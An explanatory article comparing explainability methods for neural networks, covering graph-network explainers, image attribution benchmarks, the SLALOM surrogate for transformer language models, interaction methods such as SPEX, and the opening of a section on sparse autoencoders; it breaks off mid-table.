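Three different explainers rank first across the five networks. RG-Explainer, which uses reinforcement learning to build a subgraph step by step, is best on GCN and GIN but nearly useless on Set2Set. SubgraphX, which searches through connected subgraphs and scores them with a version of the Shapley value, performs more consistently across the networks. PGMExplainer does slightly worse than guessing on every architecture in the Grid test, with a plausibility between 0.484 and 0.487.

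Across all the whole-graph tasks, GraphConv was part of the best pair on both measures. GCN was the easiest architecture to explain on average and GIN the hardest. Longa and colleagues suggest that this may be because researchers developed and tested most explainers on GCN. But for classifying single nodes, GIN with GNNExplainer led on fidelity and GraphSAGE with Grad-CAM led on plausibility. How hard GIN is to explain therefore seems to depend on the task.

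The result for GIN with GNNExplainer is also weaker than it looks. The team discarded that pair's explanations on Infection, so the result comes from Shapes alone. The detailed scores for Shapes appear to measure how far the predicted probability drops when the network sees only the explanation, so lower is better. GIN with GNNExplainer scores −0.09 on its best class, while GCN with PGExplainer scores −0.35. Five other explainers come within 0.01 of GNNExplainer on the same network and class, which suggests that the score depends more on GIN than on the explainer. The overall rankings use only the best-explained class for each pair, so they leave out failures on the other classes.

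### Networks that learn only one class

A network trained to separate two classes can learn to recognise only one and assign everything else to the other by default, which Longa and colleagues call laziness. The default class then has no compact explanation, as with the applicant whose guarantors all paid on time.

On GCN, RG-Explainer's fidelity is 0.770 for graphs with a grid and 0.370 for graphs without one. On Set2Set, it is 0.126 with a grid and 0.701 without. Set2Set may have taken a shortcut by learning to recognise ordinary random graphs and putting everything else in the grid class. If so, RG-Explainer is working properly and the network has learned something unexpected. But SubgraphX scores 0.641 on the same network's grid graphs and mostly highlights the grid, which suggests that the grid does affect Set2Set's predictions. We can't tell from these scores which interpretation is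 right.

In *Beyond Fidelity*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) studied ten explainers on seven neural networks that detect security vulnerabilities in code. Four of these detectors treat a program as a graph, and the other three treat it as a sequence of words and symbols. The explainers' fidelity scores varied widely between detectors and datasets.

The team also measured line coverage, which is the share of vulnerability-triggering or vulnerability-fixing lines that appear in the explanation. For GNNExplainer on one detector, fidelity was between 74% and 92%, but coverage of the triggering lines ranged from 7% to 64%. Cheng and colleagues conclude that fidelity alone is not enough to evaluate an explainer. That is true if the aim is to find bugs, but a faithful explainer should leave out those lines if the detector doesn't rely on them.

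Their tests suggest that this often happens. After the team repaired vulnerable code by hand, the detectors still classified much of it as vulnerable, though the detectors made fewer such mistakes on the original developers' repairs. The team also found that some text features unrelated to any vulnerability changed the predictions. They blame both the explainers and the detectors for the poor coverage, which seems fair, but the results don't show how much each contributes.

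### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

The two main kinds of image classifier process a picture differently. A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture, so its early layers respond to local patterns. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to pass information between all of them.

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) compares explainers in a benchmark called LATEC, which combines 17 explainers with 20 metrics, 11 of which measure fidelity. The team used two convolutional networks and one transformer for photographs, retina scans and satellite images. They ran similar tests on 3D scans and point clouds, which are sets of points in space.

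Three of the explainers work only on transformers. The table leaves them out and re-ranks the other fourteen by average fidelity on images, with 1 as the best.

| Explainer | Convolutional networks | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gradients | 1 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 2 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 6.5 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 4 | 11 |
| Integrated gradients | 6 | 4.5 |
| Guided backpropagation | 8.5 | 3 |
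| Plain gradients | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| KernelSHAP | 13 | 12 |
| LIME | 14 | 13.5 |

Klein and colleagues conclude that explainer rankings generally carry over from one architecture to another. This holds at the top and bottom of the table, but the order in the middle changes a good deal. The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.72 over all fourteen explainers. Expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many reference inputs, ranks first in both columns.

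The team names two exceptions: the Grad-CAM family and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output backwards through the network using special rules. Both use the network's internal structure, and the team had to adapt both for transformers. They used absolute values for the Grad-CAM family, because the maps would otherwise often have been empty, and a different set of rules for LRP. The explainers used on transformers therefore differ slightly from those of the same name used on other networks, and some of the drop may come from the adaptation.

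Too few samples may explain LIME's poor result in particular. The published settings list only ten altered images per explanation, for a surrogate that covers about 200 patches. No regression can reliably estimate 200 effects from ten examples, so the result is weak evidence about whether a linear surrogate suits these networks. However, the small sample can't fully explain the result, because LIME had the best average fidelity rank on point clouds, also with ten samples.

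An explainer's rank can change much more with the metric than with the architecture. LRP attention, a transformer-only explainer, ranks first of 17 on three fidelity metrics and sixteenth or seventeenth on three others. Even expected gradients ranges from first to eleventh. The comparison is slightly unfair because the ranks for each architecture are averages, which smooth out such swings. Still, choosing an explainer by a single metric is very risky. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024), a benchmark of eight explainers on six image architectures, also found that rankings can diverge when the test settings differ.

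### When the test breaks the image

Some of this disagreement arises because many of the metrics replace the most important pixels with black or random colours and measure how much the prediction changes. The altered image is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's output may be close to arbitrary.

Li, Du and colleagues, in *M4*, a 2023 benchmark that covers nine image networks as well as text models, included random explanations as a control. These are the scores on ResNet-50, a convolutional network:

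| Explanation | Drop with top pixels removed first | Gap between the two orders | Infidelity (lower is better) | Match with planted patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.599 | 0.008 | 3.015 | 0.078 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.628 | 0.424 | 2.496 | 1.000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.709 | 0.377 | 2.373 | 0.999 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.701 | 0.369 | 2.323 | 0.998 |

In the first column of scores, random numbers score 95% as well as Grad-CAM, because removing pixels in any order eventually ruins the picture. The next column corrects for this by taking the difference between the results of removing the highest-ranked pixels first and removing the lowest-ranked pixels first. The random explanation's score then falls almost to zero, and Grad-CAM moves from last to first among the three real explainers.

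Klein and colleagues found similar evidence in LATEC. One of their metrics, ROAD, replaces removed pixels with noisy estimates based on the surrounding pixels, which keeps the image closer to a natural one. Its rankings were negatively correlated with those of the simpler pixel-removal metrics, so an explainer that ranks high when the test blacks out pixels tends to rank lower under ROAD.

The last column of the M4 table comes from a different kind of test, in which Li and colleagues painted patches onto images, reversed the labels of those images and trained networks on them. Only the patches could lead to the correct predictions, so a good explanation had to highlight them. All three explainers did so almost perfectly. This suggests that they all find what a network relies on when the answer is simple, although a conspicuous patch is much easier to find than the features of an ordinary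 photograph.

### Separating the causes

An explainer's score can therefore differ between two architectures for at least three reasons. The explainer's assumptions may fit one model better than the other, the models may have learned different things, or the test may push one model further outside its training data. The no-free-lunch theorem is about only the first of these.

The Stars dataset shows how hard the causes are to tell apart. Longa and colleagues removed everything from its graphs except the planted pattern of one to four stars, then gave the bare stars to their trained networks. Every network classified them all as "three or four stars". The supposedly correct explanation would therefore fail a fidelity test for graphs with one or two stars. The networks may have learned to use the rest of the graph, or the bare stars may be too unlike the training graphs. These networks sum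 over all of a graph's nodes, so removing most of the graph changes the total even if the removed nodes are irrelevant.

*XAI-Units* (2025) pairs artificial datasets with neural networks that its developers built by hand instead of training, so the correct attributions are known. Artificial data gives a weaker guarantee when the model is trained. In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration tested two relatives of Grad-CAM on synthetic mammograms with known lesions. Ablation CAM matched the lesions much better than the other method, but the detector was a trained network, so Lago's team counts this match as plausibility, not fidelity.

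Researchers can also use hand-built models to test mismatch directly, but the right experiment depends on the explainer. LIME uses only inputs and outputs, so it can't distinguish a convolutional network from a transformer that computes the same function. To test LIME, researchers should change the function in a controlled way, for instance by strengthening an interaction without changing which features the model uses. Grad-CAM uses the model's internal layers, so researchers should instead build the same function in several architectures and check whether the explanation changes.

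The test itself needs controls too. One is a random explanation, as in M4, and another is the known correct explanation. It also helps to train or build the model so that it handles partly masked inputs properly, which makes the masked inputs in the test less foreign to it. With these controls in place, the results point to different causes:

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The correct explanation scores badly, or a random one scores well | The metric |
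| The correct explanation scores well, but the explainer's doesn't | Mismatch, or too few samples |
| The explainer does well on hand-built models but misses the expected pattern in a trained one | The trained model learned something else |

To check whether a high error comes from mismatch or from too few samples, the researcher can give the explainer many more altered inputs. If the error stays high, the surrogate class probably can't represent the model on that neighbourhood. For trained models, the researcher also needs several training runs per architecture, because a difference between GCN and GIN means little if two separately trained GCNs differ just as much.

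Other recent work tries to improve the scoring instead. *DeepFaith* (2025) combines ten fidelity metrics in one framework and derives from it a target for explainers to optimise, in place of known correct explanations. This could produce explainers that score well on all ten, but if the metrics share a flaw, such as a reliance on unnatural inputs, the explainers may learn to exploit it. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) cites doubts about fidelity metrics and advises against using fidelity as the only criterion. Using more metrics reduces the dependence on any one of them, but Klein and colleagues found that metrics with similar designs tend to give similar rankings, so an average over many metrics can favour the most common design.

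Hand-built networks are usually small, and an explainer that works on them may still fail on a large trained network. Planting a pattern in an otherwise normal network, as Li's team did with the painted patches, is a reasonable compromise. The researcher then has to check that the network uses the pattern, for example by moving or removing the patch and seeing whether the prediction changes accordingly.

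## Transformer language models

A transformer language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. A stack of layers updates these lists. To classify a film review as positive or negative, the model computes its output from one of the final lists, which is the first token's in models like BERT and the last token's in models like GPT-2. The output is the log odds of "positive", which is 0 when both answers are equally likely and rises as the positive answer becomes more likely.

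Most explainers give each token one number and treat the output as the sum of these numbers. In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) argue that one step in a transformer's architecture prevents it from behaving like such a sum, and they propose a surrogate that copies this step.

### Attention takes averages

A transformer layer uses attention to pass information between tokens. For each token, the layer computes an attention score for every token it can draw on. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. The layer uses the weights to average the tokens' value vectors, which are lists of numbers computed from the tokens. A small feed-forward network then transforms the result.

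Suppose two tokens have values of 4 and 0 and attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so their weighted average is 3. If we add a third token with a value of 0 and the same attention score as the first, the weights become 3/7, 1/7 and 3/7. The average falls to about 1.7, whereas in an additive model a token with a value of 0 would not change the output.

### Why repeating a word breaks the sum

Take a text that consists of the word "perfect" repeated k times, and a transformer with one layer and no information about the tokens' positions. The proof by Leemann and colleagues has four steps:

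1. The k tokens are identical, so they have equal attention scores, and softmax gives each a weight of 1/k.
2. They also share one value vector v. Their average is k × (1/k) × v, which is v.
3. The rest of the model receives only v and the classified token's own list of numbers. Neither depends on k, so the output is the same for one "perfect" as for ten.
4. In an additive model with a constant b and a weight w for "perfect", the output is b + kw. This changes with every copy unless w is 0.

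The proof also covers additive models in which a word's weight depends on its position. Going from one copy of a word to two adds its weight for the second position, so that weight must be zero, and so must the weight for every later position. The only additive models left are constants and those that depend on the first token alone.

Adding layers doesn't help, because after the first layer every position holds the same list of numbers, whatever k is, so the second layer is in the same situation as the first. *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) gives a similar proof for counting. Without position information, attention cannot distinguish the sequences 10 and 1100, because half the digits are ones in both.

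### What the proof leaves out

The proof compares texts of different lengths. If the length is fixed, a sum is an average times a constant, so a one-layer transformer that weights all tokens equally can be exactly additive. The argument about repeated words therefore applies only to explainers that delete tokens, which shortens the text, and not to those that replace them with a neutral mask token, which keeps the length the same.

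BERT also starts every text with a special token, which the proof treats like any other. A start token can reveal the length of the text, because its share of the attention shrinks as the text grows. Suppose its value is 0 and its attention weight is 1,000 times that of an ordinary token. With k ordinary tokens, each gets an attention weight of 1/(1,000 + k). If each ordinary token's value is 1,000 times its weight in some additive model, the transformer returns that model's sum times 1,000/(1,000 + k). For 30 ordinary tokens, this is within 3% of the correct sum.

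*Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, 2024) proves that one layer of softmax attention with a start token can count exactly how often each token occurs, if the token vectors are long enough for the vocabulary. Some of the models trained with a start token reached 100% accuracy on sequences of ten tokens. *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024) also found that a start token fixed severe counting failures on sequences like those in training.

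Real transformers also have position information, which Leemann and colleagues accept could in theory reveal the text's length. But they argue that the feed-forward network would then have to undo the softmax for every possible text, and there are far too many for a network of BERT's size to store the answers.

The counting argument in this reply would also imply that the small fully connected networks in their own experiments couldn't learn a sum, but they did. A network doesn't have to store an answer for each text if it can compute the sum by multiplying the average by the length.

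This may still be hard to learn. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) studies a method of counting in which attention returns 1 divided by the count. A feed-forward network then has to invert that number, and its width must grow in proportion to the length of the longest text. The paper also tested how well four pretrained models with 2 to 4 billion parameters counted tokens without reasoning step by step. Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 got much worse as the sequences lengthened. Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5 did better, but their errors grew too.

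Direct replies to Leemann and colleagues are hard to find, but the counting research addresses much of the same question, because summing token weights is the same as multiplying each word's count by its weight and adding the results. That research supports their title's claim that attention mechanisms "don't learn" additive models better than it supports their stronger claim that transformers are structurally incapable of representing such models.

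### A language with ten words

Leemann and colleagues tested transformers on an artificial language of ten words. Six words had non-zero weights, from 1.5 for "perfect" to −1.5 for "worst", and four, such as "the", had a weight of 0. The team generated random texts averaging 15 words and randomly labelled each one positive or negative, using the sum of its word weights as the log odds of a positive label. They trained BERT, GPT-2, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), and some fully connected networks on these labels.

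As the test texts repeated "perfect" more times, the outputs of the fully connected networks rose roughly in a straight line, as they should. The transformers' outputs stayed almost constant, even with more layers.

The test was harsh because long runs of "perfect" practically never occur in the training texts, and the labels carry little information about them. Four copies already give a 99.8% chance of a positive label, so ten copies give almost the same chance.

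KernelSHAP should have given each "perfect" an attribution of 1.5, but on BERT and GPT-2 its attributions were too high for short texts and too low for long ones. These attributions may describe the models correctly, although Leemann and colleagues count them as a failure of model recovery. If the output stays at 2.5 however often the word occurs, each of five copies accounts for 0.5. The transformers hadn't learned the weights, so no faithful explainer could have found them.

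### SLALOM

The proposed repair is the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model, or SLALOM. This surrogate gives each token two scores. The value v is the output that the token would produce on its own, and the importance s determines how much weight it gets next to other tokens:

output = the sum of αᵢ × vᵢ, where αᵢ = e^sᵢ / (the sum of e^sⱼ over all tokens in the text)

For example, two tokens might have values of 2 and 0.5 and importances of 1 and −2. Their weights are proportional to e¹ (2.718) and e⁻² (0.135), which gives 0.953 and 0.047. The output is 0.953 × 2 + 0.047 × 0.5, or about 1.93, whereas adding the values would give 2.5. Deleting the second token raises the output to 2, even though its value is positive, because that token lowered the weighted average.

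A four-layer BERT trained on the artificial language behaved much like this:

| Text | BERT's output | Sum of single-word outputs | SLALOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| perfect | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | 2.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| worst | −2.6 | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| worst worst | −2.5 | −5.2 | −2.6 |
| worst perfect | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.05 |

An additive model with a separate weight for each position can match the first four rows, but only if it gives "perfect" a weight of 0 in the second position. It then predicts −2.6 for the last row.

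A transformer can represent any SLALOM model exactly, even with one layer and only three numbers per token. The scores can also be recovered from the outputs. For a vocabulary of |V| tokens, this takes 2|V| − 1 runs of the model:

- Running the model on each token alone gives the |V| values.
- Running it on |V| − 1 suitable pairs of tokens gives the differences in importance.

In the example, the model returns 1.93 for the pair, so the first token's weight is (1.93 − 0.5)/(2 − 0.5), or about 0.953. The difference in importance is the natural logarithm of 0.953/0.047, which is about 3, as expected. Only differences in importance affect the output, so SLALOM fixes the importances by making them add up to a chosen constant, such as 0.

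This method works only if the model follows SLALOM almost perfectly. If the model had returned 1.98 for the pair instead of 1.93, the calculated difference in importance would have been 4.3. Leemann and colleagues call the method numerically unstable and use many more samples in practice.

Transformers were also trained on artificial data that followed a SLALOM model, and the fitted surrogate closely matched the original model. This shows that transformers can learn such a relation, but the comparison with the additive data is not fair because, according to the paper's appendix, the transformers trained on 400,000 examples of SLALOM data, 16 times as many as in the additive experiment.

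### Two ways to fit it

Leemann and colleagues offer two procedures for explaining a real text:

- **SLALOM-eff** runs the model on 5,000 random pairs of tokens from the text, then adjusts the values and importances by gradient descent. The short inputs make it fast. It took 2.0 seconds per explanation, compared with 3.9 for LIME and 11.6 for SHAP with the same number of samples.
- **SLALOM-fidel** deletes up to five random tokens from the text and runs the model on the rest. It then alternates between finding the best values for the current importances and the best importances for the current values. This took 3.8 seconds.

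SLALOM-eff and SLALOM-fidel use the same surrogate class but very different neighbourhoods. SLALOM-eff gives the model at most two words of the review at a time, while SLALOM-fidel gives it nearly the whole review.

### Predicting the output

The team fitted all the surrogates to the same texts in the artificial language, which allows a clean comparison between surrogate classes. The table gives the mean squared error on the outputs of transformers trained on the additive data.

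| Model | Linear surrogate | SLALOM |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, 1 layer | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| BERT, 12 layers | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| GPT-2, 1 layer | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2, 12 layers | 0.26 | 0.20 |

SLALOM has a clear advantage on BERT and a small one on GPT-2, but the linear surrogate also does fairly well. The true log odds in this language have a variance of about 5.6. If the one-layer BERT's outputs have a similar variance, the linear surrogate explains roughly 95% of it and SLALOM roughly 99%.

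The team also fitted an additive surrogate with a separate weight for each word in each position. It did worse than the linear surrogate on every model, although it includes the linear surrogate as a special case. Its errors must therefore come partly from the fitting procedure, which had to estimate 300 weights. This means they don't measure how well the best additive model would do.

The main test on real reviews deletes up to ten random tokens and compares the predicted change in output with the actual change. SLALOM-fidel's mean squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the next best explainer, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LIME, SHAP and LRP had similar errors, and Leemann and colleagues suggest this may be the lowest error a linear surrogate can achieve.

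SLALOM's own formula casts some doubt on this, because it implies that an additive surrogate can be accurate near a long text as long as a few tokens don't dominate it. If the deleted tokens hold a share A of the attention weight, a surrogate that gives each token αᵢ × (vᵢ − the full text's output) predicts 1 − A times the true change. When ten deleted tokens hold 1% each, the prediction is only 10% too small. When they hold half the weight, it is 50% too small.

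Some of the 70% may come from the neighbourhood rather than the softmax. SLALOM-fidel is fitted to deletions very similar to those in the test, while LIME and SHAP normally also use versions of the text with far more words missing. Fitting a linear surrogate to the same deletions as SLALOM-fidel would show how much the softmax contributes.

### Good rankings, bad predictions

An additive explainer can rank tokens correctly and still predict the model's output badly. For example, a SLALOM model might have a start token of value 0 and the words "superb" and "good", both of value 3, with "superb" given four times the weight of each of the other two tokens. SHAP, with the start token alone as its reference, gives "superb" 1.7 and "good" 0.8.

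| Tokens in the text | Model's output | SHAP's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| start, superb, good | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| start, superb | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| start, good | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| start | 0 | 0 |

The ranking is correct, since deleting "superb" lowers the output more than deleting "good". But SHAP's predictions are 0.7 too low when either word is missing, because most of the missing word's weight shifts to the remaining word. Any other additive surrogate would be off by at least 0.35 in some row.

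Insertion and deletion tests use only the ranking. An insertion test starts with an empty text and adds the top-ranked tokens first, and a deletion test removes them first. Leemann and colleagues ran both on film reviews from IMDB and restaurant reviews from Yelp, and the table averages the scores over BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2. (The paper's caption labels the first set of scores as deletion, but its text and appendix describe an insertion test.)

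| Explainer | IMDB insertion (lower is better) | IMDB deletion (higher is better) | Yelp deletion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.032 | 0.868 | 0.854 |
| SLALOM-fidel | 0.032 | 0.866 | 0.687 |
| SLALOM-eff | 0.049 | 0.852 | 0.801 |
| LRP | 0.041 | 0.850 | 0.788 |
| LIME | 0.094 | 0.731 | 0.663 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.502 | 0.172 | 0.247 |
| Plain gradients | 0.537 | 0.156 | 0.271 |

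SHAP ties with SLALOM-fidel on IMDB and clearly beats it on Yelp, even though SHAP's surrogate is additive. SLALOM-fidel's low score on Yelp may be another effect of its neighbourhood, because it learns from nearly complete reviews while a deletion test eventually removes most of the text.

LIME's insertion score is 0.024 on BERT, among the best, and 0.230 on GPT-2, where only the two gradient methods score worse. LIME's additive surrogate can't fully explain the poor GPT-2 score, because SHAP also uses one and scores 0.042 on GPT-2. GPT-2 was also a weaker classifier here, with 74% accuracy on IMDB compared with BERT's 90%.

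To rank tokens by a single number, Leemann and colleagues multiply each token's value vᵢ by e^sᵢ, where sᵢ is the token's importance. They present this product as proportional to the effect of slightly reducing the token's presence, but their derivation drops a term. The correct effect is proportional to e^sᵢ × (vᵢ − the output). For the token with a value of 0.5 in the earlier example, their number is positive but the correct effect is negative, which agrees with the rise in output when the token is removed. Their number is still useful as a measure of the token's share of the weighted sum.

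### Outside the transformer family

If SLALOM's advantage comes from matching attention, it should shrink on models without attention. Leemann and colleagues tested this on Mamba, a language model without attention that reads a text in order and updates a running summary. They measured how well SLALOM's scores identified the words that human annotators had marked as relevant in Yelp reviews. On this measure, 0.5 is chance level.

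| Model | Values | Importances |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| GPT-2 | 0.674 | 0.685 |
| BLOOM, a transformer with 7.1 billion parameters | 0.739 | 0.712 |
| Mamba, with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.615 | 0.437 |

On Mamba, the importances match the annotators' choices worse than chance, which is what we would expect if they have no counterpart in the model. But agreement with annotators measures plausibility rather than fidelity, and Mamba may rely on different words than the annotators chose.

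SLALOM-eff beat both LIME and SHAP in insertion and deletion tests on a feed-forward network that classified reviews from word frequencies, even though the network has no attention. Either SLALOM's form is flexible enough to suit other models, or these tests hardly depend on the surrogate class. Leemann and colleagues nonetheless recommend SLALOM only for models known to have attention-like behaviour.

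The two scores can help find edits that change a model's prediction. In a BERT model trained on IMDB, the words with high importance and a strongly negative value included harmless ones such as "somehow", "anyway" and "surprised". Four small edits to a review, which included adding some of these words, changed its classification from positive to negative without really changing what it said.

### Relevance propagation through attention

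LRP passes the output backwards through the network. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes LRP's main principle as conservation, meaning that the contributions in every layer add up to the output. The first version for transformers had special rules only for the attention blocks, not for the feed-forward networks.

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to the whole transformer. AttnLRP works much like gradient times input. According to *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), it multiplies each input by a gradient computed with modified rules for the attention, normalisation and other nonlinear steps. It needs only one backward pass, which took 0.02 seconds in tests by Leemann and colleagues, about a hundredth of the time SLALOM-eff took.

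Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b, Flan-T5 and vision transformers, and report that it was more faithful than the alternatives. The independent comparison by Leemann and colleagues found more mixed results. AttnLRP had the second-best fidelity under deletions, and it agreed better with the annotators than SLALOM did on BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, but it never had the best average in the insertion and deletion table.

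Modified rules don't remove the additive limit. A simple propagation rule that held the attention weights fixed would split the earlier example's output of 1.93 into 1.91 for the first token and 0.02 for the second. That would imply that deleting the second token lowers the output by 0.02, but deleting it raises the output by 0.07. AttnLRP's rules are more elaborate, but they also return one number per token. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines the gap between LRP and the effect of leaving out one token.

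AttnLRP also needs new code for each architecture. It requires access to the model's internals, so it can't explain a model available only through an online interface, whereas SLALOM can. Leemann and colleagues fitted SLALOM to OpenAI's GPT-4 models using 500 samples and the probabilities the interface returned. They warn that nothing is guaranteed when a model's structure is unknown.

### Searching for a few interactions

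In SLALOM, tokens interact only by taking weight from one another in an average. The phrase "never fails to impress" involves another kind of interaction. Suppose a model returns 2 when "never" and "fails" are both present or both masked, and −2 when only one of them is present. Each word alone lowers the output, so in SLALOM both must pull the average down, and together they would pull it down further, but the model's output returns to 2. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM doesn't cover the meaning of phrases.

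*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses a surrogate that can represent such pairs. The surrogate is a sum of terms, each of which belongs to a set of tokens and changes sign whenever one token in its set is masked. In the example, one term of size 2 for the set {never, fails} reproduces all four outputs, while the best additive surrogate predicts 0 for all four.

The difficulty is finding the right sets. A text with 1,000 tokens has about 167 million sets of up to three. SPEX relies on the assumption that only a few terms are large and that these involve few tokens. It finds them in three stages:

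1. It masks the text in patterns that sort all the possible terms into 256 groups. With few large terms, many groups contain only one of them. SPEX repeats this with three different groupings.
2. It shifts the patterns slightly. A large term keeps or changes its sign depending on which tokens belong to its set, so the sequence of signs identifies the set. SPEX uses an error-correcting code, like those that protect messages on noisy lines, to read the sequence even when other terms disturb it.
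3. It subtracts what it has found and looks for more terms.

With the paper's settings, the sample-size formula gives about 38,000 model runs for a 1,000-token text. Earlier interaction methods could handle only about 20 features.

The SPEX paper measures faithfulness as R² over 10,000 random masks, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means no better than always predicting the average output. It tests DistilBERT on film reviews and a three-billion-parameter Llama model on two question-answering datasets. For long inputs, SPEX was up to 20% more faithful than LIME, SHAP and a similar additive method called Banzhaf values. For short inputs, methods that list every interaction up to a fixed size were competitive, but the computation they need grows quickly with input length.

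These results aren't comparable with SLALOM's 70%, because a random mask hides about half the text and the SLALOM test deletes at most ten tokens.

*ProxySPEX* (2025) reduces the computation by a factor of ten. It fits gradient-boosted trees to the masked outputs and extracts the interactions from the trees, again with about 20% higher faithfulness than additive methods. It assumes that when a set of tokens has a large effect, some of its subsets do too. In the made-up example, neither "never" nor "fails" has any effect on average, so a tree that splits on one word at a time would gain nothing by splitting on either first.

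Kang and colleagues also compared SPEX's results with human annotations on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions whose answers combine facts from several documents. The annotations list the sentences needed for each answer, and the interactions SPEX found matched them well. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that a list of sentences is a poor check on interactions because it doesn't show which facts work together. It also notes that Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on only a few datasets.

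### Tests on newer models

Evidence from 2026 is limited. *DMDIntel* (2026) reports token-masking tests on several families of language models, but it designed them to evaluate its own method, which came first or second each time. Integrated gradients did well in these tests on a hate-speech dataset, apparently because it picked out the explicit slurs, although it was nearly the worst explainer in the tests by Leemann and colleagues. Which explainer looks best evidently still depends on the dataset and on how the test alters the text.

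*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) identifies another obstacle to comparing additive explainers with interaction methods. Single tokens cover less text than pairs or phrases, so a test that removes the top few items from each explanation removes different numbers of words. Agreement between explainers is no substitute for a better test. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) found that methods that agreed strongly with one another agreed poorly with measured effects inside a language model.

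Comparing a surrogate's predicted outputs with the model's actual outputs on the same altered texts avoids the problem of unequal explanations, and it works for any surrogate. The remaining obstacle is cost, since few people could afford to run a large commercial model 38,000 times per explanation, or even a tenth of that, for hundreds of long texts.

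## Sparse autoencoders on a model's internal activations

The explainers so far describe a model's output in terms of its input, such as the words of a review or the debt on a loan application. Others describe what the model computes in between. For each token, such as "Wednesday", a layer of a language model computes a list of numbers called an activation. A researcher may want to know which concepts an activation represents. A concept is a property that an input can have, such as naming a day of the week or being written in Hebrew.

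Reading the numbers in an activation one by one rarely helps, because a single number often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites each activation as a longer list of numbers, called units, most of which are zero. Ideally, each unit is active (above zero) for only one concept. Researchers have found units that respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, to sycophantic phrases and to Hebrew script.

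An SAE may still miss concepts that the model uses. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether it does depends on its design, because each design suits concepts arranged in a particular way.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of units z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂ of the activation:

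z = g(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

W and D are tables of weights, and b and c are lists of constants. The encoder computes one score per unit, and the function g decides which scores survive. The decoder has one direction per unit. It multiplies each direction by the unit's value and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimise

loss = the sum over all activations of ‖x − x̂‖² + λR(z)

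The first term is the reconstruction error, which measures how closely the SAE reproduces the activations. R penalizes active units, and λ sets the strength of that penalty.

A decoder whose three units have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild the activation (3, 4) exactly from the unit values (3, 4, 0) or (0, 0, 5). If R is the sum of the values, the penalty is 7λ in the first case and 5λ in the second, so the loss is lower for the solution with one active unit.

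The main designs differ in the function g:

- **ReLU** sets negative scores to zero.
- **JumpReLU** sets every score below a threshold to zero.
- **TopK** keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero, along with any negative ones.

| Scores | ReLU | JumpReLU, threshold 1.5 | TopK, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, −2 | 3, 2, 0 | 3, 2, 0 | 3, 0, 0 |
| 3, 1, −2 | 3, 1, 0 | 3, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0 |
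| 1.2, 1, −2 | 1.2, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1.2, 0, 0 |

ReLU SAEs usually penalise the sum of the units' values, and JumpReLU SAEs penalise the number of active units. TopK SAEs don't need a penalty because k already limits that number.

### From the encoder to the shape of a concept

Hindupur and colleagues describe these functions as projections. A projection replaces a list with the nearest list in some allowed set. ReLU's set contains all lists without negative numbers, so ReLU replaces (3, 1, −2) with (3, 1, 0). TopK's set contains only those lists that also have at most k non-zero entries. JumpReLU is the sum of two shifted projections. *AbsTopK* (2025) instead derives each of the three functions as a single step of a standard optimisation method, with a different sparsity penalty for each.

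The design fixes the allowed set before training, which limits where a unit can be active. A ReLU unit is active wherever its score is positive, which is everywhere on one side of a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). Training can move and tilt this boundary but can't bend it, and JumpReLU's threshold only shifts it.

A TopK unit is active only when its score is among the k highest. In the version that Hindupur and colleagues analyse, the scores have no constant term, so scaling an activation by any positive factor scales every score equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. A unit that is active at x is therefore also active at 2x and 10x. The region where it is active is a cone, or several cones with a common tip.

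For a unit to respond to a single concept, its region has to contain that concept and exclude the others. The shape of the region therefore amounts to an assumption about how the model arranges its concepts:

| Encoder | Where a unit can be active | Assumption about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest |
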